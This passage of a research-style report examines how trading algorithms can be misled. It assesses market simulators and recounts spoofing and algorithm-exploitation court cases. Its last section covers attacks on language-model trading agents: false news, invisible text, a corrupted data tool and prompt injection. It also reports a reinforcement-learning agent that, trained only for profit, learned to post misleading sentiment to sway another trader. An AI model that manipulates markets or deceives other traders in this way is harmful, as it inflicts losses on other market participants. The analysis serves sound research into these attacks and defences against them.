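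Leaving out these races can make an attack look stronger or weaker, depending on how the attacker trades. If it tilts the book and then sends a market order, it has to win the race, so a test without delay makes the attack look stronger. An attacker with a sell order already waiting would benefit from a race among buyers, because some of them would buy from it, so a test without races may understate its gain.

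Many exchanges also accept hidden orders, which the public book shows only in part or not at all. Hidden sell orders would absorb some of the buying that an attack provokes, so leaving them out makes the attack look stronger. But hidden buy orders at better prices would trade before the attacker's misleading buy order and protect it from accidental trades, so leaving those out makes the attack look weaker. The attack experiments do not show which effect is larger.

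Calm prices favour the attacker, because a sudden price move can fill a misleading order before the attacker cancels it. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for testing controls on trading programs and compared its prices with recorded Nasdaq prices. Over 60 seconds, the real prices were two to four times as volatile as the simulated ones. They also had more extreme moves, and their volatile periods came in clusters.

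Simulated victims usually keep the same model throughout the test, but a real firm may retrain its model or switch it off. Leaving out these responses makes a long attack look stronger, unless the attacker can use the retraining to corrupt the model. A cap on holdings protects the victim sooner, because it limits how many shares the victim can buy on a false prediction. A stop-loss can make a real victim more vulnerable than a simulated one without it, because an attacker who triggers it forces the victim to sell at a bad price.

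Most of these omissions make attacks look more effective than they would be in a real market, but several make them look less effective. Simulated damage is therefore not a reliable upper limit on real damage, and no standard discount would turn it into a real-market estimate.

### Comparing simulated data with recorded data

Researchers usually judge a simulator by whether its output has the same statistical regularities as real markets. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects these regularities from earlier research. Extreme price moves are more common than in a normal distribution, and volatile periods cluster together. Returns over periods longer than about 20 minutes are almost useless for predicting the returns that follow. Share trading is heaviest near the open and the close. The paper also covers the sizes of orders, the time between them, how long they last, and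 how far prices move when buying outweighs selling.

The researchers checked two versions of ABIDES against this list. One contained 100 traders who ignored the order book and traded on a noisy estimate of the share's value. The other contained 50 such traders, 24 trend-followers, one market maker, and 25 traders who used recent orders to estimate which prices others would accept. The researchers compared the simulations with one-minute returns of US shares from 2011 and orders for JPMorgan shares from June 2019.

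Both versions produced extreme price moves and clusters of volatility, but neither reproduced the lack of correlation between successive returns. The mixed version came closer to real data overall, but it had the least trading at the open and close, when real markets have the most. Its orders also arrived too close together.

Such checks can expose a poor simulator, but a simulator that passes them may still be unsuitable for testing attacks. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced realistic price movements, spreads and market impact. These traders never look at the order book, so a misleading order cannot deceive them. A simulated market full of them could therefore match many of the same statistics as one full of traders who follow order-book imbalances, yet respond very differently to spoofing.

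The traders in these two versions of ABIDES also follow fixed rules, whereas real traders drop strategies that lose money. Even a simulator that matched the market perfectly before an attack could therefore diverge from it soon afterwards.

Generative simulators match past data better than agent-based ones, which reproduce only some of the known regularities. *FlowLOB* (2026) describes generated order books as difficult to distinguish from real ones. In *LOB-Bench*, however, a neural network trained to tell real order books for Alphabet shares from generated ones scored 0.83 on the best generator's output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

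The same benchmark found that errors grow as a simulation runs, because each generated order becomes part of the input for the next. A short sample can look realistic even if the simulator later drifts from real behaviour. This is a particular problem for adversarial agents trained by reinforcement learning, which may act thousands of times in one simulated day.

### Measuring how a simulator reacts

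Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) distinguish two standards of realism in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*. A simulator has realism in isolation if its output looks right without an outside trader, and interactive realism if it also responds correctly to one. A replay of recorded data meets the first standard by definition but cannot meet the second.

Researchers tested a neural simulator by running various trading agents in it. Unexpectedly, limit orders moved the price more than market orders did. A market maker with an extremely simple strategy made large and consistent profits. Other agents made unrealistic profits by placing orders that exploited the inputs the simulator used to generate its next order.

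These weaknesses are serious for attack research. If limit orders move simulated prices too much, spoofing will look too effective. Coletta and colleagues also warn that a reinforcement-learning agent would probably learn to exploit the simulator's features, and its strategy could lose money in a real market. A researcher who saw an adversarial agent succeed in such a simulator would need to check that it had misled the victim algorithm, not just exploited the simulator.

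*LOB-Bench* measures reactions by comparing how prices typically move after market orders, limit orders and cancellations in real and generated data. For Alphabet, the average gap between real and generated price movements was 2.45 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) for the best generator and 126 for one of the others. This is a useful check on reactions to ordinary orders, but it does not test the response to an outsider's orders, because the orders it uses come from the recorded or generated market itself.

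Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, did add an outsider. Their trader splits a large purchase or sale into 100 market orders, and a neural simulator generates the rest of the market's activity. They compared the resulting price change with a regularity that other researchers have measured in many real markets:

I = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β

The expected price change is I = Yσ(Q/V)^β, where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the large order and V is the day's trading volume. In real markets, Y and β are both about 0.5, so the price change grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. If a share has a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises its price by about 0.1%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.2%.

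All five neural simulators reacted too strongly on all five Nasdaq stocks. Y ranged from 1.7 to almost 50, and β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so impact also grew too quickly with order size. The largest errors in Y were for Electronic Arts, the one stock missing from the training data, so the reactions become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

The researchers confirmed that the models were reacting to the trader. They repeated each test, letting the added orders trade as usual but hiding them from the neural model. In every case, the price moved at least three times as far when the model could see the orders.

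The impact also didn't fade as it does in a real market. After a large order ends, a real price typically reverses about a third of its move within one or two times the order's duration, and about half within ten times. In tests on shares of the chipmaker AMD, the price in four of the five simulators kept moving in the same direction, to a level 15–36% beyond its peak during trading. In the fifth, the price came back somewhat, but it also drifted without any added orders, so the fall may not have been a recovery.

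This error can turn a losing manipulation into a profitable one. Suppose an agent's purchases raise the price evenly by ten cents, so it pays an average of five cents above the starting price, and selling the same quantity lowers the price by ten cents. If the price rises another two cents before the agent sells, it sells at an average of seven cents above the start and gains two cents a share. If the price instead falls by a third of the initial rise, the agent sells at an average of about 1.7 cents above the start and loses about 3.3 cents a share. Fees and the spread would make both results worse. Mizuta's program learned to buy heavily and then sell at the higher price, so its success depends on how the price moves after it buys.

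Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the models' short memories. Most of the models had trained on sequences of 500 messages, while a single large order in AMD spanned about 40,000 messages. By the end of the order, the model no longer had a record of the price at the start.

In the benchmark, simulators that matched recorded data better tended to have a more realistic β for Alphabet but a less realistic one for Microsoft. A researcher who chooses a simulator by its resemblance to past data could therefore get one that reacts less realistically. The benchmark adds only market orders, so it does not measure how the simulators respond to the displayed orders that spoofing uses.

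A simulator can respond realistically to a large order and still be too easy to exploit. The one Jafree and colleagues used reproduced both the concave growth of price impact and its gradual fading. The parameter for the speed of fading was 0.168, close to the 0.19 other researchers had measured. Yet a reinforcement-learning market maker averaged a Sharpe ratio of 129 in it. No trader could expect anything near that in a competitive market, so the simulator must lack some of the risks or competition that real market makers face.

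Another approach is to change the conditions given to a generative model. In *DiffLOB*, Wang and Ventre (2026) call existing generative models of the order book "fundamentally passive" and propose a test of what they call counterfactual validity. They change a condition, for example by making the coming period more volatile, and check that the generated order book changes consistently. This can test responses to market-wide conditions, but studying spoofing requires predicting how other traders would respond if one trader added a particular order.

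### Does a displayed order move the price?

Nandi and colleagues studied this question using recorded data for five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012. They used the imbalance over the best three price levels to predict the change in the mid-price over the next second, measured in half-spreads. A half-spread is the distance from the mid-price to the best price on either side, and is roughly what a trader pays to buy or sell immediately.

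A rise of 1 in the imbalance predicted a price rise of 0.48 half-spreads for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel. For Apple, Amazon and Google, it predicted a rise of only 0.02 to 0.03. The difference is much smaller in ticks, which were one cent for these stocks, with predicted rises ranging from 0.13 ticks for Apple to 0.24 for Microsoft.

The two sets of figures measure the same price changes. Microsoft's spread was usually one cent, so its half-spread was half a cent, and 0.48 half-spreads equal 0.24 cents. Apple's half-spread was about seven cents, so a move of 0.13 cents was a tiny fraction of it.

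An attacker who trades immediately pays about half the spread on each trade, so half-spreads are the more informative unit. A swing in imbalance from −1 to 1 predicted a price change worth less than 4% of that cost for Apple and almost all of it for Microsoft. After ten seconds, the predicted effect of a one-point rise in imbalance grew to about two half-spreads for Microsoft and Intel, enough to cover a purchase and a sale.

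But the attacker could count on this only if the displayed orders caused the price move, and they can predict it without causing it. Suppose an investor buys a large number of shares, using both limit orders and market orders. The limit orders raise the imbalance and the market orders raise the price, so the imbalance will predict the rise even if no other trader looks at the order book. A spoofer who adds the same limit orders without the market orders would create the same imbalance, but the price might not rise.

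If other traders follow the imbalance, the spoofer's order could raise the price too. A market where traders follow the imbalance and one where they don't would produce the same pattern in recorded data, so we cannot use the regression to distinguish them. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that orders not meant to trade may move prices less than ordinary ones, and that they studied only one day.

In a simulator, researchers can run the same market with and without the displayed order. Nandi and colleagues did this in a standard version of ABIDES with 1,116 programmed traders. They varied the displayed quantity, measured as a multiple of the normal quantity at the best prices, and compared the effect with the one predicted from the Microsoft data. The price effects in the table are in half-spreads.

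| Displayed quantity | Distance behind the best price | Change in imbalance | Effect after 1 second | Effect after 5 seconds | Prediction for 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × normal | 1 tick | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 2 × normal | 1 tick | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 6 × normal | 1 tick | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 2 × normal | 5 ticks | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Displaying six times as much quantity tripled the change in imbalance but moved the price no further after one second. After five seconds, the difference in price movement between the two sizes was within the margin of error. The prediction from the Microsoft data was about right for small orders near the best price and far too high for the large one. A version of the market with fewer traders gave much the same result.

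The displayed orders may have affected the price by trading rather than by deceiving anyone. Those near the best price traded 5 to 9 lots each time, while those five ticks away traded less than one. A buy order that absorbs incoming sales can stop the price from falling even if nobody reads the order book. This would also explain why size made so little difference, since enlarging an order that can already absorb all the sales in the next second has no further effect. Absorbing sales is a poor way to spoof, because the attacker ends up buying the shares.

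Byrd got a different result from a simulated market in which ten of the 1,010 traders predicted prices from the order-book imbalance. Across 1,160 simulated days, spoofing harmed these ten traders, and larger misleading orders harmed them more, up to a limit. The other traders gained indirectly, presumably because the imbalance traders had been exploiting them. Nandi and colleagues' market had random traders, trend-followers, market makers and traders with an estimate of the share's value, but no group defined by its use of the imbalance.

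The effect of a large misleading order therefore depends on which traders the researchers include in the simulator. On a real exchange, nobody outside the trading firms knows how many programs follow the imbalance, how much money they trade, or whether they give less weight to orders that look suspicious.

### Trying simulated strategies on real price paths

Nandi and colleagues also replaced their simulator's price path with recorded Nasdaq prices. Strategies tuned in the simulator kept most of their measured gain on the recorded prices but often set off alerts they had avoided in simulation.

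The measured gain is the difference between a strategy's final wealth when simulated prices respond to the imbalance and when they do not. The price response reduced the strategies' losses, but they still lost money overall because they paid the spread on their trades. A gain also does not show that a strategy is manipulative, since one legitimate market maker in the same simulator benefited more from the price response than any of the tuned strategies did.

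Only the underlying price path was real in this test. Nandi and colleagues used a formula to impose the response to displayed orders, and the simulator supplied the order book and the other trades. The test shows that the gain could survive more volatile prices if the market responded as assumed, but not that real traders would respond that way. The recorded paths also came from a single day.

### What real orders could add

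The experiment by Albers and colleagues on Binance comes closest to a live test, although it was not an attack. They placed only minimum-size orders because they wanted to know when these would trade, not whether they would move the market.

In a similar experiment, a trader could measure the effect of displayed orders by choosing the side and size of each order at random and recording the price afterwards. Random choice would remove the link to genuine demand that makes the Nasdaq regressions hard to interpret. But the orders would have to be large enough to change the imbalance, so the trader would have to accept large unintended trades. Placing the orders intending to cancel them would also be spoofing.

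Noise would make even a well-designed experiment slow. In another ABIDES test, Nandi and colleagues tested whether displayed orders changed a trader's wealth over 100 simulated sessions. They could have detected an effect of about two cents a share or more, but the gains predicted from the Nasdaq data were ten to twenty times smaller. Because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of sessions, detecting gains that small would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 sessions. The simulator could at least repeat each session with the same underlying price path and no displayed order, which no real exchange can do.

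## Have traders exploited algorithms in real markets?

Traders have exploited other firms' algorithms in real markets, and court records describe how some of them did it. None of the methods in those records required machine learning. In the clearest case, two Norwegian day traders traded with a broker's pricing program over the internet and learned from those trades how it behaved.

### The Timber Hill case

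Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading, ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. In late 2007 and early 2008, the program usually quoted prices all day in three thinly traded shares: Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes the program's weakness. When somebody bought from the program, it raised both its buying and selling prices, however few shares had traded and even if most of its sell order was still unfilled.

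Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the two traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other and found the flaw independently. They noticed the automatic price changes and guessed that a computer was making them. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

They first bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal selling price. From the completed trade, they confirmed that they were dealing with Timber Hill, which an attacker could not have learned on a fully anonymous exchange. They then bought a few shares at a time, and each small purchase pushed the program's prices up another step. Once the program's buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

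A hypothetical example shows why this was profitable. Suppose the program offers to buy 1,000 shares at 99 kroner and sell 1,000 at 101, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Trader's action | Price paid or received | Program's next buying price | Program's next selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101.00 | 99.50 | 101.50 |
| Buys 10 shares, seven times | 101.50, rising to 104.50 | 103.00 | 105.00 |
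| Sells 1,000 shares | 103.00 | 102.50 | 104.50 |
| Sells 70 shares | 102.50 | 102.00 | 104.00 |

The trader spends 108,210 kroner, receives 110,175 and gains 1,965 before fees. The seven small purchases total only 70 shares but raise the program's buying price by 3.50 kroner. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the quantity traded, by half a krone per 1,000 shares, those purchases would have raised its buying price by less than 0.04 kroner, and the trader would have lost about 1,600 kroner.

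Larsen and Veiby also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. The method worked because few other people traded these shares and could disrupt the sequence, which the two men usually finished within minutes. They still lost money occasionally.

Timber Hill, a professional firm, for months ran a program comparable to Miot's simulated market maker, which ignored the size of the order-book imbalance. Such an easy target is therefore less unrealistic than it looked. However, the Norwegians' method was closer to that of Mizuta's program, because they moved the price with real purchases rather than orders they planned to cancel.

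Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances of manipulation, which earned 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, and Larsen with 30, which earned 156,442. The average was about 5,500 kroner (roughly $1,000 at the time) per instance. Police counted more than 2,200 transactions in the three companies, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.

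The exchange noticed the trading while it was going on. Its surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times between December 2007 and March 2008, and in February the surveillance department assigned an investigator. On 14 March, trading in Odfjell B became so heavy and its price so volatile that the head of the department ordered a trading halt. The charges against Veiby cover trading up to 31 March, more than two weeks after the halt.

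### Why the court acquitted them

In October 2010, the Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It imposed suspended sentences of 120 days on Veiby and 90 days on Larsen, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

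Both the majority and the dissenters thought the trades fitted the legal definition of manipulation, because they sent misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price. The traders had made the small purchases to create a price movement, not to own more shares. It also did not matter that the artificial prices were brief. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that an artificial price needs no minimum duration, in a case where a trader established an artificially low price for one second, bought 4,350 shares and could make almost 10% within minutes.

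But Norway's Supreme Court also recognised an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the definition but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, applied this exception "with doubt" (translated from Norwegian). Expert witnesses and other market participants considered the trading acceptable. The two men had acted openly and supplied no false information, and their trading had led Timber Hill to stop its irrational price changes. Their trades were also small, and because they usually left part of the program's order unfilled, other traders had little reason to think the share was underpriced.

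Webster also argued that, in automated trading generally, a firm may sensibly accept an imperfect program because fixing it would cost more than other traders can gain from its faults. She was reluctant to threaten those traders with criminal penalties for adapting to a pattern the firm had programmed. Larsen had made much the same point in his defence. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing* quotes him as saying that "any rational investor could have done what we did".

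Judge Tønder, in dissent, rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader, arguing that a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, whereas the program carried on until somebody at the firm noticed. Tønder added that the two men's only purpose was to profit from prices they had made artificial, and that they could have asked the regulator whether this was allowed. Tønder also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

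The dissent better explains how an algorithm differs from a human victim. The majority's point about scale is harder to dismiss, but it also limits the precedent, because an attacker who used the same method with more money, or in a way that misled other traders, could not rely on the finding that these trades had little potential to damage the market.

### Spoofers and the programs that follow them

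Michael Coscia used automation to spoof futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree* reports that he commissioned two programs that cancelled his large orders before they could trade, and that he cancelled well over 90% of those orders. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction on appeal in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Coscia chose the tactic himself, so his programs did not have to discover it.

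The case of Igor Oystacher, a Chicago futures trader, offers much better evidence about the victims. He entered his orders by hand, using a mouse he had set up to send large orders with one button and small ones with the other. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, accused him of misleading both human traders and algorithms.

Oystacher allegedly sold to traders whose buy orders were already waiting, which differs slightly from the opening example, where the spoofer waits for buyers to come to a sell order. Suppose other traders are waiting to buy 100 contracts at the best price, and Oystacher wants to sell 200. He adds buy orders for 300 contracts behind theirs. Some programs treat the longer queue as a sign of demand and add buy orders for another 120. He then sends a sell order for 200 at the same price, using a software function that cancels his buy orders at almost the same moment. The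 remaining buy orders, for 220 contracts, belong to other traders, who buy all 200 from him. Without the false orders, he could have sold only 100 at that price.

At a 2016 hearing in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher*, two trading firms described how disappearing orders had affected their algorithms. Judge Amy St. Eve set out their evidence in her findings. Citadel, one of the five largest traders in the main S&P 500 futures contract, used "book pressure", a measure of buying and selling interest in the order book, as one of its three main signals. In 2013, it noticed a sharp fall in its profits and cut its trading in that contract by more than half. Its analysts went back through the data and found large orders that disappeared just before somebody traded in the opposite direction.

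The other firm, CGTA, was a market maker whose algorithms also relied on book pressure. The algorithms treated the large orders as real interest from several traders and added their own orders. The false orders were then cancelled, and within two to eight milliseconds a trade in the opposite direction had filled CGTA's orders. Its algorithms tried to cancel those orders but almost always failed.

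CGTA's head trader, who knew what the firm's own programs did, testified that they reacted to displayed orders, which the Nasdaq regressions could not establish. The evidence does not show how often such orders succeeded, because CGTA's staff began with trades on which the firm had lost money.

The trading records also fit the accusation. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor who testified for the CFTC, examined each time Oystacher cancelled orders on one side of the market and traded on the other. The table shows the average share of contracts that traded.

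| Futures market | Orders on the side he cancelled | Orders on the side he then traded | His other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 4.0% | 69.1% | 36.5% |
| Natural gas | 2.2% | 50.4% | 25.2% |
| Copper | 3.2% | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| VIX (expected share-price volatility) | 1.2% | 54.5% | 18.1% |
| S&P 500, June 2013 | 2.8% | 65.2% | 32.2% |

These figures alone do not prove deception, because any order that a trader cancels quickly is unlikely to trade, and Oystacher priced the orders on the other side to trade at once. His use of partly hidden orders is harder to explain innocently. In crude oil, he partly hid 94% of the orders on the side he traded, but only 6% of those on the side he cancelled. A trader who wanted to fill both kinds of order would have the same reason to hide the size of each.

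Between 1% and 4% of the contracts on the cancelled side traded anyway. In the earlier example based on Apple shares, the gain disappeared if 0.6% of a misleading order traded by accident. The CFTC accused Oystacher of trading this way for more than four years. If the scheme was profitable, he presumably gained more from each intended trade, or lost less on each accidental one, than the example assumed.

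According to Greenberg Traurig's *Significant Developments in Spoofing Cases*, Oystacher and his firm, 3Red, argued that the CFTC had analysed too narrow a group of trades and that the other firms' statements were self-serving. Their expert called Bessembinder's analysis fundamentally flawed. CGTA's head trader stood to receive money as a whistleblower if the CFTC won, which St. Eve took into account. But both firms had complained before they knew whose orders these were, and other firms sent similar complaints to exchanges in Chicago and Germany.

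Judge St. Eve restricted Oystacher's trading while the case continued but refused the CFTC's request to bar him from certain markets. She also accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove a trader intended to cancel orders, as Clifford Chance's *U.S. Court Determines That Circumstantial Evidence Can Prove Manual Spoofing* (2016) explains. The case was settled, so no jury weighed the evidence. The agreed court order, set out in the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016), found that the defendants had spoofed five kinds of futures contract on at least 51 trading days. It required them to pay $2.5 million and accept an independent monitor for three years.

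### How the victims and the spoofer adapted

The victims in this case adapted, unlike the fixed programs in most simulations. Citadel cut its trading and built a tool to find the pattern. The tool searched for moments when more than half of the quantity displayed on one side disappeared just before a trade of at least 200 contracts on the other. CGTA sometimes switched its algorithms off, and it built a similar tool meant to recognise spoofing before they traded.

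These precautions were expensive. CGTA estimated its direct trading losses at about $100,000 over two years, and said the business it gave up was a significant further cost. Citadel estimated its losses in the millions, but this figure combined trading losses with profits it missed by trading less. A spoofer can therefore cost a victim far more than the spoofer gains. An experiment that measures only the victim's losing trades would leave out these missed profits.

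Oystacher's trading also changed after the CFTC filed its complaint. Bessembinder compared the earlier trades with some from February 2016 in Treasury futures and found the same overall pattern, but slower and with less extreme quantities.

### Sarao and the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of causing the crash with an algorithm designed to spoof stock-index futures (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). He was the second person convicted of spoofing, according to the Indiana Lawyer.

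Sarao's conviction does not establish that his orders caused the crash, because a court can convict a spoofer without deciding whether the false orders moved the price. The official US report of September 2010 focused instead on a fund manager's very large automated sell order, placed in a market that was already under strain, and did not mention Sarao.

Both explanations could be partly right. False sell orders might have made the market look weaker and caused some programs to stop buying, leaving fewer buyers for the fund's real order. Nobody can rerun the day without Sarao's orders to see how those programs would have acted, so the crash is poor evidence that an attacker can bring down a market by fooling algorithms.

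People also disagree about how much damage spoofing does in general. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, told The Indiana Lawyer that the distortion is too brief to do as much economic harm as other forms of manipulation. That may be true of the price, but Citadel reduced its trading for months, so spoofing can affect how much others are able to buy and sell long after the false orders are gone.

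### Luring trading bots on Ethereum

On Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency transactions, some trading bots watch for other people's pending trades. When a bot finds a large purchase, it buys first, which pushes the price up, and sells immediately after the purchase goes through. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how two brothers designed a strategy to take money from the operators of these bots.

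The brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, are graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. US prosecutors alleged that they took $25 million in about 12 seconds in April 2023. The brothers allegedly baited the bots with what looked like a profitable opportunity, relying on their predictable reactions, and then exploited a bug in software that most of the network's transaction checkers use. Only the bait resembles an attack on how a trading algorithm makes decisions, and the case does not show that it would have earned anything without the bug.

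DL News called the case the first criminal prosecution to centre on profits from the order of transactions on Ethereum. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and the related charges, so they will not face a second trial. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found prosecutors had not shown the brothers made any false statement that mattered, which wire fraud requires.

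Clarke said that she was not deciding whether their conduct was right, or whether it broke some other law. She also noted that the transactions did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that baiting algorithms would be legal on a stock or futures exchange, where such rules exist.

### What an outsider can find out by trading

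No exchange lets traders query a trading program directly, but in the Timber Hill case, Larsen learned some of what queries would have shown by making small trades and watching how the program changed its prices. He needed only a few of these trades because the program followed a simple rule and was nearly alone in the market. In S&P 500 futures, an attacker would struggle to tell which of many programs had responded to an order.

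Oystacher did not need to solve that problem, because book pressure is a common signal and a false order could mislead any program that used it. So a person with no inside access can exploit either one predictable program in a quiet market or a signal that many programs share in a busy market.

Neither case supports the claim from research on adversarial samples that tiny, carefully computed changes can fool a sound model. Timber Hill's program did respond to tiny trades, but this was because it followed a crude rule that two people could spot by eye. The orders that misled Citadel were large, often exceeding everything else on display.

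The victims' programs may not have been learned models either. Citadel's analysts used market data to develop its algorithms and may have fitted some of the rules to that data, but the court's account of the testimony does not cover this. The false orders would have misled a program with hand-written rules just as easily if it treated book pressure as a reason to buy.

Attackers may also not bother with machine learning because simple methods are enough. If a large order at the best price can mislead other traders' programs, training an agent adds cost for little gain. That could change as more firms build tools like Citadel's, which looks for one known pattern. An agent that learns by trial and error might find a pattern that such a tool does not cover.

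### Who would know about a machine-learned attack?

None of these cases involved machine learning, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has used it to attack trading algorithms. The victim of such an attack would first see its profits fall, which can happen for many ordinary reasons. Citadel needed a team of analysts to find the pattern and still did not know who was responsible. Even if it had identified the trader, it would not have known whether a person, a fixed program or a trained agent had chosen the orders.

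Exchanges and regulators are the outsiders most likely to recognise a machine-learned attack. An exchange can link orders to an account, and a regulator can also demand the trader's software and question the people who wrote it, but they have to suspect the account first. The attacker would normally know about the attack, unless the agent learned to manipulate the market while its owners thought they were training it only to make a profit. Cartea and colleagues' work suggests that this could happen.

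Attackers and victims rarely have a reason to publish. An attacker who did would lose the profits and risk prosecution, and a victim would reveal a weakness to its competitors. Citadel took its evidence to the regulator and an exchange, and the details became public through the court case. Academic researchers want to publish, but they have worked only with simulators and recorded data.

Public cases also appear late. Prosecutors charged the Norwegians about two and a half years after the first trades in the indictment. The CFTC's complaint against Oystacher came almost four years after the earliest trading it covered. Even in the Ethereum case, where $25 million disappeared within seconds, the indictment came 13 months later. A machine-learned attack that began in 2025 might easily still be under investigation, or might not have been noticed.

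The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against past attacks if attacks are more likely to become public. If, for illustration, each attack independently had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, five attacks would produce no public case 59% of the time, and thirty would produce none 4% of the time. An empty public record would then be good evidence that there had not been dozens of attacks, but weak evidence that there had not been a few.

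## Are traders built on language models easier to mislead?

Traders built on language models are easier to reach than programs that read only the order book, because an attacker can influence them by publishing text. In tests on recorded data, false news often changed their decisions. The effect on their profits was much less consistent, and some of the attacked traders ended up with more money.

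### Publishing instead of trading

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. A trading agent built on one typically receives prices and news, and sometimes social-media posts or the output of other software tools. It then returns a decision to buy, sell or hold.

Unlike a misleading order, a false post costs almost nothing and carries no risk of being filled. Tilting the order book also takes more money for a large company than for a small one, but a false post costs the same for either. The idea of misleading trading models with text predates language-model agents. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how repeating an influential person's post with a word or two changed could mislead models that predict share prices.

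Corrupting a tool's output is harder, because the attacker needs access to the software that supplies it. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent's data feed by replacing its data tool with one that showed a false 61% fall in Microsoft's share price and a similar fall in Apple's. The agent spent 78% of its cash on shares in the two companies.

### An agent that learned to post

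An attacker can also combine text with trading. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent control of both in a reduced version of ABIDES, which replayed recorded Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund from five days. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A small language model turned the score and some recent orders into a social-media post.

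The victim was a simple trader that, about once a minute, read a random sample of posts, including the agent's. It used another model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then traded in the prevailing direction. The agent was not told to deceive anyone, nor was it told what its second number did. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

Byrd compared this market with one that had the same two traders but in which the agent could not post. When the agent could post, its average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and the victim's average daily loss rose by 14%, from about $17 to $20. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the victim's trades to its own advantage.

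However, the agent gained $270 more a day while the victim lost less than $3 more, so almost all the extra profit came from elsewhere. The victim's trades may have moved the price, which would have let the agent sell at a better price to the recorded traders, who cannot react. The extra profit could also be luck. The agent's profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and a result at least that good would occur about 9% of the time if posting made no difference.

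Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the victim, the agent made more than $500 on average in its training hour but only about $20 in a later period of the same day. The experiment is a plausible example of an agent learning to use false text when trained only for profit, but it doesn't show that the agent could do so in a market it had not seen.

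### False news on recorded markets

Several studies have tested false information on traders that use language models to read the news. In the hidden-text study mentioned earlier, Rizvani and colleagues used a program that combines an LSTM's price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines about ten large US companies. They altered the headlines about one company on one day in a 14-month replay. They either used look-alike letters to stop the program from recognising the company's name or added invisible text that made good news look bad to it. A human reader would not have noticed either change.

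Yan and colleagues fed invented news to agents trading Nasdaq shares over one month of recorded market data. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used software that rewrites real news about Bitcoin, favouring the kinds of change that have already altered the targeted agent's decisions. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave short, visible false reports about US companies to an agent based on the model GPT-4o-mini.

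The table compares each trader's return with and without the false information.

| Study | Recorded market | False information | Change in return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Ten US shares, 14 months | Look-alike letters, one company on one day | −3.7 on average, −17.7 at worst |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Ten US shares, 14 months | Invisible text, one company on one day | −3.2 on average, −17.7 at worst |
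| Yan and colleagues | Nasdaq shares, one month | Invented news | −6.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Bitcoin, 60 days | Rewritten news every day | −1.2 |
| Wang and Saxena | Six US shares, two months | Repeated false good news | +13.1 on average |
| Wang and Saxena | Six US shares, two months | Repeated false bad news | −3.1 on average |

The effect on decisions was clearer. In Wang and Saxena's main test, which covered 15 shares and 3,750 runs, false information changed the agent's action or order size 62% of the time. Text containing new instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, changed either one only 14% of the time. The agent repeated its original decision in all 150 runs without added text, so these changes were not random.

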